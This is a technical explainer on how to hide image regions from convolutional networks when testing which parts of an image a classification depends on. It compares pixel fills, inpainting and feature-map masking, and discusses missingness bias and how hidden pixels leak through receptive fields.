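# Hiding Image Regions from Convolutional Networks: Pixel Fills and Masking Inside the Network

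## What it takes to hide part of an image from a convolutional network

A convolutional network is a neural network that passes small grids of learned weights over an image, layer after layer, and outputs a score for each class on a fixed list. To find out which parts of the image a score depends on, researchers hide a region, run the network again and compare the two outputs.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, illustrate the idea with a photograph of a dog in its owner's arms. Pet dogs often appear in photographs with people, so a network may have learned from its training images to count a human figure as evidence for "dog". Hiding the owner should show how much the person contributed, because the 'dog' score will fall further the more the network relied on them. Hiding the snout or the paws tests parts of the dog in the same way. As in any experiment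 that removes one factor and keeps everything else the same, the result is only as good as the removal. But pixels can't be removed from a photograph without something taking their place, and the network responds to the replacement as well.

### From pixels to a class score

The basic operation is the convolution. A kernel, which is a small grid of weights (often 3×3), slides across a larger grid of numbers. At each position, the network multiplies every weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016, *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*). The sum fills one cell of a new grid, the feature map. A colour image enters as three grids, for red, green and blue. Each layer has many kernels. Each kernel spans all the grids that the layer receives and produces one feature map for the next layer.

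The stride is the distance between one kernel position and the next; a stride of two roughly halves the width of the map. Even with a stride of one the map shrinks, because the kernel has to stop when it reaches the edge. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of ten layers of 5×5 kernels, which cut an image of 240×240 pixels down to 200×200 and so lose 30% of its area. The usual remedy is zero padding, a border of zeros around the grid. For an input of width i, a kernel of width k, a stride s and p zeros on each side, the output has width

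o = ⌊(i + 2p − k) / s⌋ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down.

ResNet-50, a fifty-layer network that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, is a useful example because much of the research on masking uses it. Its first layer applies 7×7 kernels with a stride of two to an image of 224×224 pixels. With three zeros on each side, the formula gives an output width of 112. Next, a pooling layer slides a window over the map and keeps one summary number per position. Here that number is the maximum of a 3×3 window, and a stride of two reduces the width to 56. Later groups of layers reduce it to 28, 14 and then 7, while the number of feature maps grows from 64 to 2,048.

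Batch normalisation comes directly after each convolution. In a trained network, it shifts and rescales every feature map by amounts fixed during training, which keeps the values in a workable range. An activation function (ReLU) then turns negative values into zeros. Both operations act on each cell separately, without mixing neighbouring values. However, the shift in batch normalisation affects masking because it usually changes zeros to other numbers, so a region of zeros does not stay zero on its own.

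A skip connection copies the input of a block of layers and adds it to the block's output, cell by cell: y = F(x) + x. The input therefore reaches later layers by two routes, through the convolutions and around them. At the end of the network, global average pooling replaces each of the 2,048 final maps with the mean of its 49 cells, and a last layer computes the class scores from those means. Every cell has the same weight in the mean, whether it lies over the dog or a patch of paint.

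A pixel can affect a cell in a feature map only if it lies in that cell's receptive field, which *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) defines as the region of the input on which the cell depends. After one layer of 3×3 kernels, the receptive field is three pixels wide. Each further layer of the same kind adds two pixels, and strides multiply the amount that later layers add. In ResNet-50, the receptive field of a cell in the last map is more than 400 pixels wide and the image is only 224, so in theory nearly every pixel can affect nearly every cell in that map.

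Pixels in a cell's receptive field influence it very unevenly, however. A pixel at the centre reaches the cell along many more paths through the layers than a pixel at the edge. For the simplest case, a stack of n convolutions with k×k kernels, equal weights and no activation functions, Luo and colleagues derive a bell-shaped falloff in influence with a standard deviation of √(n(k² − 1)/12). Twenty layers of 3×3 kernels give about 3.7 pixels, against a full receptive field 41 pixels wide. Real networks are more complicated, so the exact figure should not be applied to them. Still, a distant pixel's influence is typically faint but not zero, so a test that needs hidden pixels to have no influence cannot ignore it.

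### Why there can be no hole in the input

Every cell of a feature map is a sum of products, each multiplying a weight by a number from the grid below. Leaving out the product for a missing cell gives the same sum as setting that cell to zero, so skipping a cell has the same effect as an actual value of zero there.

Setting hidden pixels to zero can produce a strong response to an edge that isn't in the photograph. A 3×3 kernel with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right responds to vertical edges. Over a plain wall with brightness 5 everywhere, the sum is −15 + 0 + 15 = 0, so the kernel detects no edge. If the pixels under its left column are hidden by setting them to zero, the sum rises to 15. Other fill values give other sums, and the false response disappears only where the fill happens to match its surroundings.

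Convolutional networks regularly process zeros of this kind in the padding around the frame. During training, the weights adapt to that border, which is straight and always in the same place. A picture of a living room with a block of zeros in the middle, however, is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the images in the training set, and training puts little constraint on what the network does with it.

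A vision transformer, by contrast, cuts the image into patches, turns each into a token (a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position) and relates the tokens to one another by a mechanism that works for any number of them. One can therefore remove a region by deleting its tokens and running the model on the rest, which is known as token dropping. He, Chen and colleagues (2021) train transformers this way in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, leaving three quarters of the patches out of the encoder's input.

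The advantage comes from dropping tokens, not from the transformer itself. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a transformer that recognises a tumour in a brain scan but switches to "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant parts of the image, although the tumour is still visible. Convolutional networks have no equivalent of token dropping. Their kernels move over a complete grid, which *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives as the reason they cannot naturally ignore missing regions.

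### What a clean removal would require

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, set two conditions for a masking method. The output must not depend on the hidden pixels or on the mask itself, so that only the visible pixels affect it.

Let x be the image and m the mask, a grid of ones and zeros in which 1 marks a visible pixel and 0 a hidden one. Let F(x, m) be the output of the masked run. The output is independent of the hidden pixels if F(x, m) = F(x′, m) for any two images x and x′ that agree wherever m is 1. To test this, one can change the hidden pixels, run the network again with the same mask, and see whether the output changes. The pixel values that replace the hidden region are called the fill, or often the baseline in papers. Filling the region with one constant colour always meets this condition, because the original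 pixels never enter the network. Blurring the region fails, because the blurred values are computed from the pixels they replace. Content leakage occurs when hidden content still reaches the output.

Independence from the mask is harder to define. Complete independence is probably impossible, because the visible pixels and their positions reveal the shape of the gap. Even when the masked tokens are dropped from a transformer, the remaining tokens carry their positions, so the transformer could in principle recognize a person-shaped gap among them, although Balasubramanian and Feizi credit token dropping with making it completely insensitive to the mask's shape. A more practical requirement is that the mask should not serve as evidence for or against any class.

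Painting over the dog's owner is a poor way to hide them from the network, because it changes the image in three ways at once. Balasubramanian and Feizi distinguish the loss of content, the new colour, and the shape of the mask. The experimenter wants only the first change, the removal of the owner's face and hands. The new colour, say a flat area of grey, may itself resemble something or may simply make the image less like anything in the training set. The grey area also has an outline, here that of a person with something in their arms.

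One run yields a single score that combines the effects of removing the person, adding the grey and leaving the outline. If the score for "dog" falls, the person may have mattered, or the grey may have disrupted the network's handling of a dog that is still in full view. If the score holds, the person may have been irrelevant, or the outline may have supplied the same cue as the face and hands. The test can therefore overstate or understate the person's importance. Jain and colleagues call the systematic part of this error missingness bias, a shift in predictions caused by how a region is hidden rather than by the loss of its contents.

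Further runs can partly separate the causes. Repeating the test with the same mask in another colour keeps the lost content and the outline the same, so any difference comes from the fill. The outline is harder to isolate, because a mask of a different shape nearly always covers different pixels.

### The jobs that need masking

The standard test goes back to Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They wanted to know whether a classifier locates the object in a picture or gets by on the surroundings. Their method was to slide a grey square across the image and record the probability of the correct class at each position. The result is an occlusion map, in which each position p receives the value

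φ(p) = f(x) − f(x with the square at p),

where f is the network's score for the class, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) write it in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The cost is one run per position. A square of 32 pixels that moves in steps of 16 across a 224-pixel image has 13 positions per row, by the same formula as for a kernel, and so needs 169 runs.

In one picture, of a Pomeranian with a ball, the network identified the breed correctly for most positions of the square. When the square covered the dog's face but not the ball, the network predicted "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map in the fifth layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the class score was most sensitive to the wheel. A region can strongly activate a feature map without being the region that most affects the class score.

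Three pictures illustrate the method but don't establish how often any result occurs. The grey square has the same colour and outline at every position, an advantage that later methods often lack. If a grey square were enough to ruin the prediction by itself, it would have done so everywhere. Only the content underneath and the contrast between the grey and its surroundings vary. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) reports that Zhou and colleagues used random pixel values instead of grey in 2014. This changes the fill but keeps the advantage.

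Zeiler and Fergus also covered the same facial part in five photographs of dogs and measured how consistently this changed the network's internal features. In the fifth layer, covering an eye or the nose gave inconsistency scores of 0.067 to 0.079, compared with 0.107 for random places on the dog, which suggests that the layer represents these parts similarly across animals. In the seventh layer, the scores were nearly equal, at about 0.069 for the facial parts and 0.073 for random places.

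An occlusion map measures how the network's output changes when one patch is hidden and the rest of the image stays visible. It therefore misses redundancy. If either eye alone is enough for the network to answer "dog", hiding one eye changes nothing, so both look unimportant. Attribution by random masking instead hides many random combinations of regions and estimates how much each region contributes across them. The best-known example is LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on the masked images.

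Tests that rank attribution maps start from such finished maps. They delete regions in the order of importance that a map assigns and check whether the prediction changes as fast as it should if the map were right. Removing a whole object, as with the dog's owner, tests whether the prediction depends on that object at all. For this, the mask must follow the object's contour closely. For example, testing how much the class "sunglasses" depends on the glasses requires covering them while leaving the nose and ears in view.

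These tasks pose different problems for a masking method. A sliding square hides a small area and its outline stays the same, so a crude fill may do little harm. Random masking and ranking tests can hide half the image or more, often in scattered pieces, so the fill makes up much of the network's input. Hiding a whole object may cover only a modest area, but the outline is most informative in this case.

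## Painting over the region: black, grey, noise, blur and generated fills

The most direct way to hide a region is to change the picture before it enters the network. Take the image x, the mask m and a second image r of the same size, which holds the fill. The masked image is

x̃ = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ r,

where ⊙ multiplies two grids cell by cell, so visible pixels keep their values and hidden ones take theirs from r. Nothing inside the network changes, so the procedure also works on a classifier whose weights are out of reach.

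Papers differ on whether a mask value of 1 marks a hidden pixel or a kept one. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, use 1 for hidden pixels, so combining their formula with a mask in the opposite convention keeps the region and hides everything else. Some methods also allow values between 0 and 1, for instance when they learn the mask by gradient descent. If 1 means kept, a pixel with a mask value of 0.2 retains a fifth of its original difference from the fill, so a faint copy of the hidden content shows through any fill.

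### What each fill removes and what it adds

Every fill in the table below removes at least the region's fine detail. The fills differ in what they replace it with and in whether the new values still depend on the original pixels.

| Fill | Value of a hidden pixel | What it adds | Depends on the hidden pixels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (blackout) | Zero brightness in all three colours | A flat dark shape with a hard edge | No |
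| Dataset mean (greyout) | Average colour of the training images | A flat grey shape, usually with a softer contrast | No |
| Random colour | One colour, drawn afresh for each image | A flat shape whose contrast varies from image to image | No |
| Noise | A new random colour for each pixel | Speckle, with small edges everywhere | No if the noise replaces the pixels, yes if it is added to them |
| Blur | Weighted average of the original pixels around it | A smooth patch in the original colours | Yes |
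| Image mean | Average colour of the whole image | A flat shape in a matching tone | Slightly, unless the average leaves out the hidden pixels |
| Local mean | Average of the visible pixels in a small window | A smooth continuation of nearby colours | No |
| Interpolation | Values carried inwards from the mask edge | A smooth patch with almost no edge | No |
| Generative inpainting | Content that a second model predicts from the visible part | New texture or new objects | No, if the second model receives only visible pixels |

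Filling a region with a constant colour removes its content completely, but the result depends on the colour. In a linear model f(x) = w·x + b, replacing pixel i with the fill value rᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ). This change is zero for a pixel that already has the fill colour, however large its weight. Convolutional networks aren't linear, but blacking out a black object also leaves their input unchanged, so the object will look irrelevant.

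In medical images, this can hide the disease. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of pressure recordings from the oesophagus, where low values can mean that the normal waves of contraction are absent. A black fill has the same low values as the pathology. The paper discusses Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the network's sensitivity along a path from a fill image to the real one. Its formula contains the same difference xᵢ − rᵢ, so the same cancellation occurs.

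For ordinary photographs, a grey fill tends to disrupt the network less than a black one. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that a ResNet-50 performed better when regions were greyed out than when they were blacked out. Grey, as the mean colour, is closer to most surroundings, so the contrast at the mask edge is usually lower, though it may not be in a snow scene or a night photograph.

Noise has no flat areas, so kernels that detect edges find small edges throughout the region, which is as unusual in a photograph as a flat block. "Adding noise" can mean replacing the pixels with random values, which deletes the content, or adding random values to the pixels, which only degrades it. Balasubramanian and Feizi class the second kind, along with blur, as partial perturbations. These keep the image closer to the training data, but they measure only how sensitive the network is to that particular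 damage. A network that tolerates blur will barely react to a blurred face even if it relies heavily on the face.

People easily underestimate how much information survives a blur. Agarwal and Nguyen took 2,000 photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly and applied a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 10 pixels to each entire image. The network still gave the correct class an average probability of 0.32, compared with 0.001 for guessing among 1,000 classes. Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell by eye what their own blurred images showed. They used the same standard deviation but cut the averaging window off at 21 pixels, which by calculation makes the blur little more than half as wide as the stated value implies. Blurs reported as "σ = 10" in two papers may therefore hide quite different amounts of information.

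Local fills avoid this leak by averaging only visible pixels. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) uses the average of the visible pixels in a 15×15 window. The window reaches only seven pixels from its centre, so in the middle of a large hole it contains no visible pixels to average. Neighbour padding fills the hole ring by ring from the edge inwards, so it can fill a hole of any size. Balasubramanian and Feizi designed it for use inside the network, but the same averaging works on an image. A variant called noisy linear imputation solves for all the hidden pixels together and adds a little noise. Some papers use "local mean" differently, for the average colour of the entire image, including the hidden part.

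### Zero can be black or grey

Many programs hide a region by multiplying the image by the mask, which sets the hidden cells to zero. The colour that zero represents depends on where in the program the multiplication happens.

Image classifiers usually normalise their input. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, each colour channel becomes

z = (x − μ) / s,

where μ is the average of that channel over the training images and s its standard deviation. For ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual averages are 0.485 for red, 0.456 for green and 0.406 for blue, and the standard deviations are 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. A zero placed in x, before this step, is black, and the network receives about −2.12, −2.04 and −1.80. A zero placed in z, after the step, corresponds to x = μ, which is the mean grey. Multiplying by the mask thus gives blackout or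 greyout depending on the order of two lines of code.

Agarwal and Nguyen call the same fill "zero pixels" in one place and grey in another. Both descriptions are correct because they set the pixels to zero after normalisation, when zero represents the ImageNet mean, which is a grey. Other networks take values from −1 to 1, where zero is a medium grey close to that mean but not equal to it. Some programs normalise inside the model, so the input passed to the model is still on the scale from 0 to 1, where zero is black.

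Noise fills have the same problem. Uniform noise between 0 and 1 covers the full range of colours if applied before normalisation. Applied afterwards, it gives red values only between 0.485 and 0.714, which look like a pale speckle with no dark pixels. Noise from a standard normal distribution suits the normalised scale, but on the original scale about two thirds of its values are impossible for a pixel. The quickest way to check a fill is to undo the normalisation (x = z·s + μ) on the exact input to the first convolution and look at the picture.

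The first layer's zero padding is added after normalisation, so it is equivalent to a mean-grey border around the image. This may be one reason grey fills disturb a network less than black ones.

### What black patches do to a network's predictions

Jain and colleagues tested how the fill affects predictions. They divided each of 10,000 photographs from the ImageNet validation set into 196 patches of 16×16 pixels, then removed more and more of the patches. They painted the patches black for a ResNet-50 and dropped the corresponding tokens for ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. They removed patches in random order, most salient first, or least salient first. They took each patch's salience from a map of a standard ResNet-50's sensitivity to each pixel, and used the same order for both networks.

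In one example, a photograph of a flatworm, the ResNet-50 gave a wrong answer whichever kind of patch was removed: "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling". A grid of scattered black squares looks something like a crossword. The transformer still answered "flatworm" or switched to "sea slug".

Over all the photographs the pattern was the same. With half of the patches blacked out at random, the ResNet-50's answers crowded into a few classes that had nothing to do with the pictures, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Jain and colleagues measured the crowding by class entropy,

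H = −Σ p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the share of all images that the network assigns to class c. Entropy is highest when every class gets an equal share, which is roughly what happens on the intact photographs. It fell sharply for the ResNet-50 as patches turned black and stayed high for the transformer.

This is their most telling measurement. Losing half of a photograph should cause mistakes, but mistakes from missing content should vary with the photograph. The network might label a flatworm as a sea slug, or a terrier as another breed of terrier. When it labels thousands of different pictures as mazes, the cause must be the black squares they have in common.

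The other two measurements support the same conclusion, though somewhat less strongly. The ResNet-50 changed its prediction quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first, whereas the transformer kept its prediction after large parts of the image were removed. Salience is only a rough guide to which patches affect a network's prediction, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge, so some of the early patches may have mattered. They also used WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by meaning, to measure how far the changed predictions were from the original ones. Once a quarter of the image was black, the ResNet-50's new predictions were largely unrelated to its original ones, while the transformer's were still related.

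The experiment compares two networks that also differ in how patches were hidden, so either factor could explain the difference. Jain and colleagues therefore also blacked out patches for the transformer. This degraded its performance less than the ResNet-50's, but more than dropping its tokens did, so both the architecture and the blacking out contribute.

Changing the colour did not help much. Filling with the dataset mean, one random colour per image or a random colour per pixel gave results close to those for black. Blur reduced the bias but left content in the image. Patches of 14 to 56 pixels all produced the bias, although it was weaker for the largest. Irregular segments that follow the contours in the image also produced it, so the bias does not require a square grid.

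In a test similar to the case of the dog and its owner, Jain and colleagues trained networks to list all the objects in a scene, then removed the people from 21,634 photographs, leaving any area that overlapped the box around another object. Blacking out the people changed the ResNet-50's list of other objects more than dropping their tokens changed the transformer's. Some of those changes may reflect the loss of useful evidence, since a person holding something makes a tennis racket more likely, and the comparison can't separate that effect from damage caused by the fill. It does show that blacking out a person in one part of a picture can accompany changed answers about another part.

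These results date from 2022 and the convolutional networks tested were older designs, from 2014 and 2015: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, a version of ResNet-50 hardened against adversarial inputs, Inception-v3 and VGG-16. The main networks were also trained only on cropped and mirrored photographs, and a ResNet-50 trained with blacked-out patches behaves quite differently. More recent work often still uses ResNet-50: *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* again shows one misclassifying masked pictures, this time into plausible but wrong categories. Tests on newer convolutional designs such as ConvNeXt are hard to find. Anyone working with one should repeat the entropy measurement, which needs no labels and only a few lines of code, before assuming that the mazes do or don't appear there.

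### Scoring the fills themselves

The many maze predictions show that a fill can do harm, but not which fill is best. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) compared eleven fills on ResNet50V2, a 2016 revision of ResNet-50. The paper was about attribution maps, whose ranking changed with the fill, but it also measured the fills directly.

Six of the eleven fills don't depend on the image: zero, the dataset's mean colour, its median colour, a random colour, uniform noise and normal noise. Of the five that do, one is the image's average colour, and two shuffle the hidden pixels, one across the whole image and the other only within a neighbourhood. The last two use the Fourier transform, which represents an image as a sum of wave patterns, each with a strength (magnitude) and an alignment (phase). One scrambles the magnitudes and the other scrambles the phases.

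Picard and colleagues replaced more and more of each image with the fill. They used the average of the network's raw class scores to measure how much information the fill removed, taking lower scores to mean that more was gone. To measure distance from the training data, they took the features that the network computes just before its class scores and calculated how far the masked image's features were from those of the nearest training image.

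No fill both lowered the scores well and kept the images close to the training data. The fills that lowered the scores most pushed the images furthest from that data, while fills that stayed close left more for the network to recognise. This trade-off is plausible for blur-like fills, which stay realistic by keeping some of the original image.

Any constant colour removes all the information in the hidden pixels, so if black and grey get different removal scores, the difference comes from how the network responds to the colours themselves. The removal score therefore combines leftover content with evidence that the fill supplies. It may also overlap with the other measurement, because an unfamiliar input can lower the class scores even when no information has been removed. This could explain part of the trade-off.

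In a simpler experiment in the same paper, Picard and colleagues gave the network images that consisted entirely of fill, testing eight kinds. For several of them, the network predicted a class with high probability, although an empty image should leave it undecided. A fill that looks blank to people can therefore support a class on its own, and it can probably also shift a prediction when it covers part of a photograph. This check takes only a minute, but passing it is no guarantee, because a fill that is neutral alone may still form a suggestive shape next to visible content.

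### A fill computed from the network

If neutrality depends on the network, one can search for the image that the network itself treats as empty. Picard and colleagues do this by optimisation. Let h(x) be the list of features that enters the last layer, 𝓕⁻¹ the inverse Fourier transform, a the average magnitudes of the training images, and θ the phases. They look for

θ* = arg min ‖h(𝓕⁻¹(a·e^{iθ}))‖²,

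and use r = 𝓕⁻¹(a·e^{iθ*}) as the fill. Fixing the magnitudes gives the fill the same balance of coarse and fine detail as an average photograph. Gradient descent then adjusts the phases until the features are as close to zero as possible. With features of exactly zero, the last layer would have nothing to work on, and the class scores would equal its constant terms.

This target is hard to reach for a ResNet because each feature is the mean of 49 cells. The ReLU prevents any cell from being negative, so the mean can be zero only if all 49 cells are zero. Picard and colleagues produced the optimised images for nine networks and found that they looked very different depending on the architecture, training data and augmentation. On ResNet50V2, the optimised fill removed more information, by their measure, than the standard fills did, and it stayed closer to the training data.

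The comparison somewhat favours the new fill, because the search drives the features, and with them the class scores, towards the values that the evaluation rewards. The distance measure favours it too, because an image with zero features is only as far from the training data as the smallest training feature vector is from zero. Picard and colleagues give this short distance as an explanation of why the method works. It also means that being close to that one training image may be only weak evidence that the fill resembles a photograph.

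The search is also not guaranteed to find the best solution, as Picard and colleagues note. It needs access to the network's weights, and each network requires its own fill, so two networks being compared no longer receive the same masked images. The fill is optimised as a complete picture, but masking uses only a piece of it, placed beside unmasked parts of the photograph. Cells near the border combine fill and photograph, and nothing in the objective keeps them quiet or removes the outline of the mask.

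### The dispute over generative fills

Generative inpainting gives up on neutral values and tries to complete the picture instead. A second model, trained to fill holes in photographs, looks at the visible part and paints something that could have been there. Chang and colleagues give the idea a precise meaning. They treat the hidden region as unobserved and ask what the classifier would predict on average over everything it might contain:

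p(c | x_v) = E[ p(c | x_v, x_h) ], with x_h drawn from p(x_h | x_v).

Here c is the class, x_v is the visible pixels, and x_h is one possible set of values for the hidden pixels. The distribution p(x_h | x_v) is unknown, so an inpainting model is used in its place, and samples from the model are used to estimate the average.

The main argument for generated fills is that they give the classifier an image more like those it was trained on. Agarwal and Nguyen show the problem with grey fills using a photograph of a freight car, which their ResNet-50 recognised with a probability of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey square reduced the probability to 0.391, but greying out pieces of the background while leaving the car visible reduced it to 0.003. Taken literally, these results would suggest that the background matters far more than the car. Inpainting the same regions often caused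 smaller drops, and the probability collapsed only when the car was removed entirely.

Agarwal and Nguyen also tried to measure how thoroughly each fill removes an object. They cut the birds out of 1,000 photographs, using outlines from a segmentation network, and filled the gaps in four ways. An Inception-v3 network identified the correct species in 92.3% of the original photographs, 26.4% of those with blurred birds, 13.3% with grey fill, 8.9% with inpainting and 4.4% with noise. They conclude that inpainting removes the bird better than blur or grey. Their summary says that blurred and greyed-out birds are three times as recognisable as inpainted ones, but this is true only of blurred birds; greyed-out birds are about one and a half times as recognisable.

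Inpainting may also give lower accuracy than grey because it can blend away the bird-shaped outline. A grey fill contains none of the bird's plumage, so its 13.3% accuracy must come from the background, stray pixels that the segmentation missed, or the outline. Noise keeps the same outline as grey but gives the lowest accuracy of all. Low accuracy can therefore mean that the fill removed the evidence or that it disrupted the network, and this test cannot distinguish between the two.

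Chang and colleagues compare fills by the importance maps they produce. On 1,971 photographs, maps made with a strong inpainting model had a smaller share of their highlighted area outside the box around the object than maps made with mean colour, blur, random colour or weaker generative fills. This favours inpainting only if the classifier relies on the object, because a map of a classifier that relies on the background should highlight areas outside the box.

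Balasubramanian and Feizi object that an inpainting model may restore what the experimenter wanted to hide. If the experimenter masks a dog's snout, the model will most likely paint another snout in its place. The convolutional network's prediction then stays the same, and the snout appears not to matter. They describe this as a leak of hidden information, but the inpainting model can paint a typical snout from the surrounding ears and eyes alone, without any information from the original pixels.

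The disagreement is over which question to ask. If the question is what the classifier would predict without having seen the region, the fill should restore the snout, because anyone who sees the rest of the head can infer it. The region adds little to what the visible pixels already imply. But an inpainted image that still contains a snout is useless for testing whether the network uses snouts. Someone checking a network for reliance on a suspicious feature is nearly always asking the second question.

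Picard and colleagues make the same objection using the background. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If an attribution map correctly highlights the snow and the experimenter removes it, the inpainting model uses the husky and any remaining snow as context and paints more snow, which restores the cue. Masking the dog instead makes things worse, because the model fills the dog's place with snow and enlarges the cue. In this example, the fill fails when a test is most needed, because the network has learned the wrong thing. They add that two very different masks can lead to nearly the same completed picture, and so to the same score. The result then depends more on the inpainting model than on the regions under test.

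Inpainting models also have trouble with certain masks. Agarwal and Nguyen used a model trained to fill holes from their surroundings. It continued the background convincingly when they hid a bird, but when they kept the bird and hid the background, it added feathers and beaks to the background. This problem affects every experiment that keeps a small region and hides the rest, and probably random masking at high rates too.

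Generated fills also take much longer to compute than a grey square, which takes almost no time. Agarwal and Nguyen slide a 29×29-pixel square in steps of three pixels, which gives 66×66 = 4,356 positions. Their inpainting model needs 0.2 seconds for a 512×512-pixel image on a graphics processor, so at that speed filling every position in one photograph would take more than 14 minutes, before running the classifier. Averaging over several completions, as the formula of Chang and colleagues strictly requires, multiplies the time again. Sridhar and colleagues cite this complexity, and the artefacts that such models introduce, as a reason to look for other remedies.

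One way round the snout problem is to specify what the generated image must leave out. Geiger and colleagues generate a healthy version of each diseased scan and use it as the reference image for Integrated Gradients. They tested this on oesophageal pressure recordings, chest X-rays and brain scans in which the diseased area was already marked. In the pressure recordings, 85% of the attribution fell outside the marked area with an all-zero reference, compared with 72% with the better of two generated references. The drop was smaller for the X-rays (92% to 85%) and the brain scans (65% to 60%). These figures don't apply directly to masking, because the method replaces a whole reference image and does not hide a chosen region. The method also needs a clear opposite to generate, such as a healthy version of a diseased scan, and a photograph of a dog with its owner has no equally obvious opposite.

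## Masking a single later layer, and why hidden pixels still get through

Any fill puts something into the input that the network can react to. Single-layer masking avoids this by leaving the photograph intact and hiding the region inside the network. The whole image passes through the early layers, the experimenter sets the cells over the region to zero in one feature map, and the remaining layers continue from there. If h stands for the layers up to that map and g for the layers after it, the output is

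F(x, m) = g(h(x) ⊙ m′),

where m′ is the mask shrunk to the grid of the chosen map. No colour appears in the photograph, but the layers in h process the hidden pixels before the mask takes effect.

### Shrinking the mask and placing the zeros

Dai, He and Sun introduced the method in *Convolutional Feature Masking for Joint Object and Stuff Segmentation* (2014). To shrink the mask, they find the pixel at the centre of each cell's receptive field and assign every mask pixel to the nearest centre. They average the mask values assigned to each cell, then threshold the average at 0.5 to get a one or a zero. Finally, they multiply every feature map in the layer by this small grid.

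Using an ordinary image-resizing function on the mask can shift it. In the usual ResNet-50, the receptive fields in the last map are centred at pixels 0, 32, 64 and so on. Resizing treats the same cells as 32-pixel blocks centred at 15.5, 47.5, 79.5 and so on, so the mask is off by about half a cell.

In a residual block, the experimenter should apply the mask after the skip connection has been added and the result has passed through the ReLU. If they zero only the convolutional branch, the skip connection adds the region's features back in.

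Dai and his co-authors wanted to label the objects in a picture, which meant classifying about 2,000 candidate segments per image. Earlier methods cut each segment out of the photograph and ran the network on it separately, which created artificial edges that were not in the training images. With feature masking, the convolutional layers run once and all the segments share the result. Extracting the features took 0.12 seconds per image at a single image scale, compared with 17.9 seconds for the earlier method, and the labels were more accurate.

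Masking a later layer also saves computation when making an occlusion map. If the mask is applied after the third of ResNet-50's four stages, the first 13 blocks run only once for all 169 positions of the sliding square, and the last three run separately for each position.

### How far a hidden pixel reaches

Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the width of a receptive field after L layers:

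r = 1 + Σ (k_l − 1) · s₁ · s₂ · … · s_(l−1), summed over l = 1 to L,

where k_l is the kernel width of layer l and s_l its stride. Each layer adds its kernel width minus one, multiplied by all the earlier strides. Kernels of width one add nothing, and neither do batch normalisation and ReLU. Where skip connections create several routes, the widest one counts.

In the common version of ResNet-50, which has its strides on the 3×3 convolutions, the receptive field is 7 pixels wide after the first convolution. Max-pooling adds 4 pixels, which makes 11. The first stage has three 3×3 convolutions that add 8 pixels each, which brings the width to 35. In the second stage, the first 3×3 convolution adds 8 and halves the grid, so the other three add 16 each and the width reaches 91. The same calculation gives 267 after the third stage and 427 after the fourth. Published figures vary with the placement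 of the strides. The table for the software library *receptive field* lists 483 for a version that halves its maps earlier.

Suppose the mask hides a 96×96-pixel square in the middle of a 224-pixel image, and the experimenter zeroes every cell whose receptive field is centred in that square. The table counts the remaining cells that hidden pixels can influence.

| Mask applied after | Grid | Receptive field (pixels) | Cells set to zero | Remaining cells within reach of hidden pixels |
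|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 112×112 | 7 | 2,304 | 297 of 10,240 (3%) |
| Max-pooling | 56×56 | 11 | 576 | 153 of 2,560 (6%) |
| First stage | 56×56 | 35 | 576 | 513 of 2,560 (20%) |
| Second stage | 28×28 | 91 | 144 | 385 of 640 (60%) |
| Third stage | 14×14 | 267 | 36 | 160 of 160 (100%) |
| Fourth stage | 7×7 | 427 | 9 | 40 of 40 (100%) |

After the third stage, every remaining cell can carry information about the hidden square, even those in the corners. Masking earlier reduces the leak, but more layers then process a block of zeros with a hard edge, which is also the problem with painted fills. Layer masking instead applies the mask at every layer.

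The mask also deletes information about the visible surroundings, because the zeroed cells have wide receptive fields too. In the example of the dog and its owner, zeroing the cells over the owner may remove some of the evidence about the dog.

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a network that shows how large the mismatch between cells and pixels can be. They modified VGG-16, an older convolutional network, so that its last feature map had 14×14 cells. They then fixed at zero all the weights that connect the bottom nine rows of that map to the next layer, and trained the network on ImageNet. The zeroed weights act like a permanent late mask.

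The nine masked rows of cells correspond to 144 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 64% of its area, but only the lowest 54 pixel rows, 24% of the area, have no influence on the output. Receptive fields in this map are 196 pixels wide and their centres are 16 pixels apart, so each one extends 90 pixels beyond its own strip on either side. The lowest unmasked row of cells covers the image down to pixel row 80, so its receptive fields reach down to row 170. The masked network classified 66.5% of the validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the mask. Taimeskhanov and colleagues attribute the small loss to most objects in ImageNet photographs being near the centre.

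### Why the leak is strongest near the mask edge

Because influence falls off in a bell shape, most of a cell's content comes from the middle of its receptive field, which Luo and colleagues call the effective receptive field. Adding layers widens this region but shrinks its share of the full field. Skip connections make the region smaller, since a signal that bypasses a 3×3 convolution does not spread sideways.

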